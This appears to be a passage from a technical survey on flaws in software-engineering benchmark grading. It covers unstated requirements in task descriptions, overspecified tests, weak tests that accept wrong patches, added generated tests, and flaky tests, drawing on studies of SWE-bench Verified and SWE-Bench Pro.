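Expert reviews take hundreds of hours, and two studies from late 2026 try to replace part of that work. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) uses a program that reads each test's source code and lists the names, file paths and exact values the test depends on. If passing requires a detail that the description doesn't state, Ding calls this a specification-oracle gap. The "oracle" is whatever decides if an answer is right, here the tests. On examples set aside for checking, 89.2% of the dependencies the program reported were real, and it found 92.9% of those that existed.

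Ding applied the program to SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues' benchmark of long-running development. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 contain a test that depends on a name or path that an agent can't find in the description or infer. In 35 published runs, groups of code that are built together failed 80.6% of the time when they had such a dependency, and similar groups without one failed 48.4% of the time.

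That comparison alone doesn't show that the hidden names caused the failures, because the affected code might also be harder to write. Ding therefore took the reference solution, which is known to work, and withheld one hidden name from it. The tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases, so one unstated name is usually enough to fail an otherwise correct solution.

The problem depends strongly on how builders write their task descriptions. In four other benchmarks, Ding found hidden names or values in a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions were release notes or language-model summaries. Ding found almost none in tasks that the builders had screened or had written to fit their tests.

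Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, look for a wider range of mismatches, including tests that check the wrong function or accept only one of several reasonable results. They ask two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether the F2P tests would pass every correct fix written by competent developers who know the project and have read the description, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. A score of 1 or 2 means yes, and a score of 3 or 4 means that some reasonable fix would fail. A task counts as overspecified only if both models give it at least 3.

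The researchers checked this method on 206 tasks that they hadn't used while developing the instructions. The two models flagged 100 (89%) of the 112 tasks that earlier human audits had identified as overspecified, and four (4%) of the 94 that annotators had approved and nearly all leading agents had solved. These are all clear cases, so the method's accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

The method flags 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but this explains only part of the gap. Among tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, the averages are 41% for flagged tasks and 93% for the others.

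### Regrading failed patches with looser tests

A low solve rate doesn't show that the failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, for example by accepting any clear error message instead of one exact sentence. They then regraded patches that had failed only F2P tests. A loosened test had to meet three conditions:

1. At least one F2P test still fails without a fix.
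2. The reference patch still passes all the tests.
3. Agents' patches that resolved the task before still resolve it.

The model produced acceptable tests for 93 of the 108 flagged tasks that had such patches, and declined to change the other 15. Of 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the revised tests. In django-11790, for example, a login form should limit the length of a username. The original test requires the limit to be stored as the number 255, but many agents stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page. With the loosened test, 22 of 23 patches passed.

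Looser tests will pass more patches even if the originals were fair. As a control, the researchers told the model to loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. It did so for 76 of them, and 29% of the failed patches for the 79 tasks then passed. Most of the newly passing patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. Some of the 61% are probably wrong patches like these.

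In a further comparison, the model received the same instructions for flagged and control tasks, did not see the judges' comments, and could leave the tests unchanged. It changed none of the 79 control tasks but loosened the tests for 82 flagged tasks, and 49% of the patches for flagged tasks then passed. This comparison is not fully independent of the original judging, because the same model had been one of the judges and may have repeated its earlier judgments.

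The three conditions also can't detect a test that has become too loose. The issue in pylint-4661 is a request for the program to stop keeping data in a hidden folder in the user's home directory and follow a standard that puts it in `~/.local/share`. The original test requires a cache folder, and none of the 30 submissions passed it. All 30 passed the loosened test, including patches that use the location named in the issue. But the loosened test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to choose.

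If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit. Adding the missing detail to the description, as Dan and colleagues did, avoids the risk of accepting wrong patches, but it requires running the agents again. It can also make a task easier than the request a real programmer would have faced.

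### What counts as unfair

Estimates for the same 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro range from 15% to 66%, mostly because researchers count different things. The table includes another automated audit, from *SWEPatchTest* (2026), in which a language model scored the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100.

| Source | What it counts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | Tasks with published evidence of a defect | 113 |
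| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks of any kind | 200 |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks of any kind | 249 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that would reject some reasonable fix | 258 |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Tests scoring below 80 | 270 |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason | 480 |

Reviewers who look for unfair tests also tend to find too many. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected the audit's claims about 45 of the 200 flagged tasks, most often claims that a description gave away the solution. Aggarwal and Hu told their judges to flag a task if any reasonable fix would fail, even if most developers would make the choice that the tests expect. By that standard, a test can be overspecified without lowering any agent's score. The judges flagged four supposedly sound tasks, and nearly all the leading submissions passed them.

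Some unstated requirements are fair because an agent can find them in the code. If the issue about `average([])` says only that it shouldn't crash, returning `None` may look as reasonable as returning 0. But if `median([])` and every similar function in the project already return 0, a careful programmer would do the same. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the project's files for this reason, and the agents judged fewer tasks broken than the engineers did. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the description and the tests, so they could easily mistake a project convention for an arbitrary requirement.

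A task that no model solves may also just be difficult, as Cuadron and Gupta concluded about 575 of the unsolved requests in BOBA-Bench.

Unfair tests don't necessarily change how agents rank. Ding removed the affected tests from SWE-Milestone and found that the overall ranking stayed the same, although scores within individual projects shifted. The removed tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original names. In Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, by contrast, 28 of the 30 submissions changed rank, by up to ten places.

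The closeness of the scores probably explains much of the difference. Only 43 tasks separate the first and last of those 30 submissions, or about one and a half per place, while their gains from looser tests differ by up to 27 tasks. One submission using GPT-5.2 gained 60 tasks and rose from 23rd to 14th. One of the two that had tied for first gained 38 and fell to fourth. A lead of a few tasks on SWE-bench Verified can therefore easily depend on which unstated details an agent happened to match, though the new order isn't necessarily right, since some of the patches behind it may be wrong.

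## Added tests that expose wrong patches

A patch can pass every listed test and still be wrong. The fail-to-pass (F2P) tests may check too little of the requested change, or the pass-to-pass (P2P) list may leave out tests for other code that the patch breaks.

Suppose an agent fixes the `average` function with Patch D, which returns 0 if `numbers == []` and otherwise divides as before. Patch D passes tests 1 to 4 but still crashes on `average(())`, because an empty tuple isn't equal to an empty list. A reference patch that checks the length would handle both. The P2P list can also miss a wrong patch, as described earlier, if the grader runs only the test file for `average` and so doesn't detect the wrong numbers in the project's reports.

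To find such patches, researchers run extra tests on patches that a benchmark has already accepted.

### Running every developer test

The easiest tests to add are those that the project's developers wrote but the grader doesn't run. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used them to check 877 accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified from three agents. For each patch, they ran all of the project's test files once with the agent's patch and once with the reference patch, and noted every test that failed only with the agent's patch. They then reran each of these tests 20 times with the reference patch and dropped the flaky ones. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as a check for spaces at the end of a line.

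| Agent | Accepted patches | Found wrong | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| Learn-by-Interact | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

One of CodeStory's wrong patches was for django-13279. To resolve this issue, a patch must make Django write session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor between requests, in an older format when a certain setting is on. CodeStory's patch passed the tests in the files that the pull request had changed, but it failed a test in another file. That test covers Django's existing function for reading the older format, which apparently couldn't decode what the patched code wrote.

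Twenty reruns usually miss a test that fails in only 1% of runs, so some of the 68 rejections could be due to rare flaky failures. Rerunning the tests with the agent's patch would have been a better check, because a rare failure is unlikely to happen twice in a row. However, the researchers later inspected a sample of patches by hand and judged all 11 of the rejected patches in it to be wrong, which is some evidence that most of the rejections are sound.

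### Comparing an agent's patch with the reference patch

Developers' tests can't catch faults that no developer thought to test for. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, a program that looks for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the reference patch. It records which functions call the changed code, then prompts the language model GPT-4o mini, with both patches and the surrounding code, to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

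This rule is a weak filter for flaky tests. If a test fails in 5% of runs regardless of the patch, it has a 46% chance of passing all 20 runs with one patch and failing at least one with the other. Requiring the test to fail all 20 runs with the other patch would exclude nearly every flaky test, but would also miss patches that introduce an intermittent fault.

PatchDiff found different behaviour in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue descriptions didn't specify the behaviour.

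One of the wrong patches, for sympy-22714, removed the symptom without fixing the cause. SymPy failed to create an ordinary point when automatic evaluation was off, and wrongly reported that the point had imaginary coordinates. The reference patch corrected the faulty check, but the agent's patch skipped that check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

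Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed all the developers' tests. Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the sample, added the wrong patches that only the developers' tests had caught, and estimated that 11% of accepted patches were wrong. This would have inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points on average. The 11% counts only patches that were clearly wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%.

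### How UTBoost generates tests

In *UTBoost*, Yu and colleagues also have a language model write new tests, but start from the issue and the project's existing tests. The model, GPT-4o, first chooses the three files where a new test is most likely to belong, then the functions and lines within them. It then writes the tests, making 61 attempts per task, most at settings that make its output more varied. UTBoost runs the tests on both the reference patch and the accepted patches. If the results differ, two researchers read the tests and patches and decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

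In seaborn-3010, for example, a function that fits a curve to data must handle missing values. The original test has a data point missing both its x and y values. IBM's agent removed missing values from the x and y lists separately, which works in that case. The new test covers the case where only an x value is missing, which leaves the lists with different lengths and makes the patch raise an error.

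The researchers found inadequate tests for 23 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 170 of the 599 accepted patches for those Lite tasks (28%) and 92 of the 584 for the Verified tasks (16%). Together with the parser corrections described earlier, they exposed 176 wrong patches in Lite and 169 in Verified.

In Verified, 77 of the 169 wrong patches (46%) were found only because of the corrected parser. A builder who sees wrong patches accepted should therefore check the parser before writing new tests.

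Yu and colleagues found that the corrections changed 18 of 44 rankings in Lite and 11 of 45 in Verified on the leaderboards of 15 December 2024. Amazon's Q Developer Agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, Amazon's agent had seven fewer solved tasks and devlo had three fewer, so they tied at 53.6%.

UTBoost compares an agent's accepted patch with the reference patch, so it can only examine tasks that at least one agent has solved. It can miss weaknesses in the tests that no agent's patch has yet exposed.

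### Breaking the reference patch on purpose

Two studies from 2026 avoid this limitation by making their own wrong patches. They use mutation testing, in which researchers introduce faults into working code and check whether any test fails. If a faulty version of the reference patch passes every listed test, the tests have a gap, and a language model can write a new test to close it. Patch D could be such a version of the `average` fix, and the new test would check that `average(())` is 0.

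In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered the reference patches of all 500 Verified tasks, partly with fixed rules such as replacing `>` with `>=` and partly with a language model. In 385 tasks (77%), at least one altered patch passed all the tests. The model produced 1,014 acceptable new tests for 211 tasks. These lowered the scores of the ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Repeating the whole process twice gave similar average drops.

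The difference between 77% of tasks and at most nine points shows that a gap in the tests often does no harm, because it matters only when an agent makes the particular mistake that the tests miss.

Such a mistake by an agent can affect distant code. The issue in django-11276 requires a change to how `escape()` writes special characters in a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, has to undo this escaping before it processes links. The reference patch updates both functions, but the agent Trae updated only the first, and the original test didn't check the second. A test that sends a link through both functions catches the error.

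*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), led by the same researcher as UTBoost, reported much larger drops. The team first had GPT-5 write tests for lines related to the reference patch that the existing tests never ran. They then generated faulty patches and added tests to reject them. The finished tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (19.8%) from 30 agents, including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks.

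Both studies include the following five agents, which makes it possible to compare the effect of their tests on SWE-bench Verified scores:

| Agent | Original tests | With Li and colleagues' tests | With the SWE-ABS tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
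| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

Both sets of tests reject many accepted patches, but the SWE-ABS tests lower these agents' scores by about twice as many points. TRAE also falls to third of the five with the SWE-ABS tests, while it stays first with the other set. A corrected score therefore depends heavily on who wrote the extra tests.

The weakness also appears in SWE-Bench Pro, which was much harder for the agents of the time. On 150 of its tasks, the SWE-ABS method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

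### When a new test copies the reference patch

All of these methods use the reference patch to determine the correct answer. A generated test can therefore require a detail that the issue doesn't specify and reject a correct alternative. For example, the issue about `average([])` mentions only a list. If the project never calls `average` with a tuple, a test that rejects Patch D arguably enforces the reference patch's way of detecting an empty list.

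*SWE-ABS* illustrates weak tests with a real example, django-10973, that raises the same question. A developer asks Django to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches don't, so they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. This would be a real fault if someone's settings stored the password as a number. But the request, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention that case, and the patches do what it asks with any text password.

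Li and colleagues rewrote each reference patch without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another. They discarded any new test that failed on a rewritten version, because it probably depended on how the code was written. They also had a language model look for tests tied to the reference patch. Together, these checks removed 23% of the candidate tests. The rewriting alone couldn't find every such test, because a rewritten patch still prints the same error message and returns the same values. All the rewritten versions will pass a test that requires one exact message, even if other messages would be acceptable.

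Li and colleagues then inspected 66 of the 329 rejected patches and found at most one whose rejection was doubtful. If the sample was representative and their judgments were right, probably no more than about 7% of all the rejections were doubtful.

*SWE-ABS* told the model to generalise tests that were too specific, for example by replacing a check for an exact error message with a check for a few key words. An inspection of the results for all 500 tasks still found tests tied to the reference patch in 53, and those tests were revised or removed. *SWE-ABS* calls this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues point out, it is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

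Without the 53 tasks, there are still 1,683 rejected patches and an average drop of 11.2 points, so most of the effect doesn't depend on them. The other 501 rejections come from 45 of the 53 tasks, or about 11 per task, compared with about eight in the other strengthened tasks. Some of the revised tests may therefore still be too strict, though those tasks may also be easier to get wrong.

Even perfect added tests would only stop wrong patches from passing. They can't restore the points that agents lose when overly strict tests reject correct patches. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that loss at up to 12 points on the same benchmark, so the 62.2% for TRAE in the table is not its true score either.

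### Measuring both kinds of error

A test suite should reject wrong patches and accept correct ones, and passing with the reference patch is weak evidence of either. *SWEPatchTest* measures both by running tests written by coding agents on a large collection of patches. It has 619 tasks with 27,749 patches that passed the official tests and 54,830 that failed them. For each agent's tests, it reports:

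- **Reference recognition:** the share of tasks where the tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch.
- **Wrong-patch detection:** the average share of wrong patches that the tests reject.
- **Correct-patch acceptance:** the average share of correct patches that they accept.
- **Joint validation:** the share of tasks where the tests recognise the reference patch and judge every other patch correctly.

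GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest joint rate, at 9.2%, although its tests recognised the reference patch in 59.3% of tasks. Its tests rejected 88.6% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones, but its joint rate was only 5.5%.

A high joint rate is hard to reach because the average task has about 133 patches. If a test suite judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would judge all 133 correctly in only 26% of tasks. The separate rates for wrong and correct patches are more useful for deciding whether to add such tests to a grader. A grader that used GPT-5.6 Sol's tests without further checks would reject about half of all correct patches.

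The official tests decide which patches are labeled correct, so when an added test disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. In one task, Caddy, a web server, failed to start if a setting listed more than one network address. The issue didn't specify the order of the addresses or whether an empty setting should cause an error. The official tests check the order but GPT-5.6 Sol's test didn't, so it accepted a patch that was labeled wrong, and that label is hard to justify. Its test also required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch that was labeled correct.

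*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) examines whether stronger tests also help agents write better patches. The researchers took tests that four programs had written from bug reports and ran them on deliberately faulty versions of the reference patch. They called a test lax if at least 20.2% of these versions passed it but failed the developers' test. This threshold was the median for tests that met the F2P criterion, so it split them into two equal groups. Tests that rejected the reference patch formed a third group, called misaligned.

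The researchers then gave each test to an agent as a guide while it fixed the bug:

| Test given to the agent | Cases | Solved without the test | Solved with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

The rigorous and lax tests had all failed before the reference patch and passed after it, but only the rigorous ones helped.

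In sympy-21612, SymPy left out the brackets around a fraction in a denominator, which changed the value of the formula. A lax test checked only that the output differed from the original wrong output. It accepted a patch that rearranged this formula so that it didn't need the brackets, but left the fault in place in other formulas. A rigorous test checked the exact output for two formulas and rejected that patch.

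### More tests and more flaky tests

Wang and colleagues recommend running all developer tests by default, except those that check only coding style. This would catch more of the damage that patches cause, but it would also let more flaky tests affect every verdict.

Suppose one test in 1,000 is flaky, and each flaky test fails independently in 1% of runs. A P2P list of 50 tests then contains 0.05 flaky tests on average. By the formula for a whole task, the grader would reject about 0.05% of correct patches by chance. With a list of 6,000 tests, about six would be flaky, and the grader would reject 5.9% of correct patches.

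Suppose 23 of an agent's 300 accepted patches damage code that only the full suite covers, which is close to the share that Wang and colleagues found. Switching from 50 tests to 6,000 would expose those 23 patches but also reject about 16 of the 277 correct ones, so about two in five of the new rejections would be mistakes.

Rerunning each failed test 20 times with the reference patch would clear only about three of the 16 correct patches. Rerunning each test once with the agent's patch, and counting only repeated failures, would clear nearly all 16. As with majority voting, though, the grader would usually miss an intermittent fault in the patch itself.

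Another option is to run only the tests that a patch could affect. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system for making code faster, chooses them from a record of which lines each test executes, because running the full suite is impractical on large projects. This cut the number of tests by between 47% and 99%. For the 6,000 tests in the example, that would leave between 60 and 3,180, and the share of correct patches rejected by chance would fall to between 0.06% and 3.1%. But the selection depends on what each patch changes, so two agents attempting the same task could be graded on different tests. Editing a widely used function would trigger more tests, and therefore more flaky ones, than fixing the problem elsewhere.

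Tests aimed at a known gap add much less risk of rejecting correct patches by chance. Li and colleagues added an average of about five tests to each task they strengthened, which lowered scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points. In a study of different agents by Wang and colleagues, running all developer tests lowered scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points. Even if one in 100 of the new tests were flaky, ten times the rate assumed above, five of them would reject only about 0.05% of correct patches by chance.

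Generated tests need their own check for flakiness. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a study of tests in open-source projects, used a program to flag code that often makes tests flaky. It flagged tests written by agents about 1.4 times as often as tests written by people, mainly because the agents' tests used random values or files carelessly. A flag doesn't prove that a test is flaky. Flaky tests are a problem because they reject some faulty programs by chance, so researchers who count those rejections can overestimate how good the tests are. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing tests, therefore runs each suite three times on the correct program and removes any test whose result changes.

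Targeted tests also don't replace the full suite, because they mostly check behaviour related to the reference patch. An agent may break something the reference patch didn't change, and an old test in another file may be the only one that fails.
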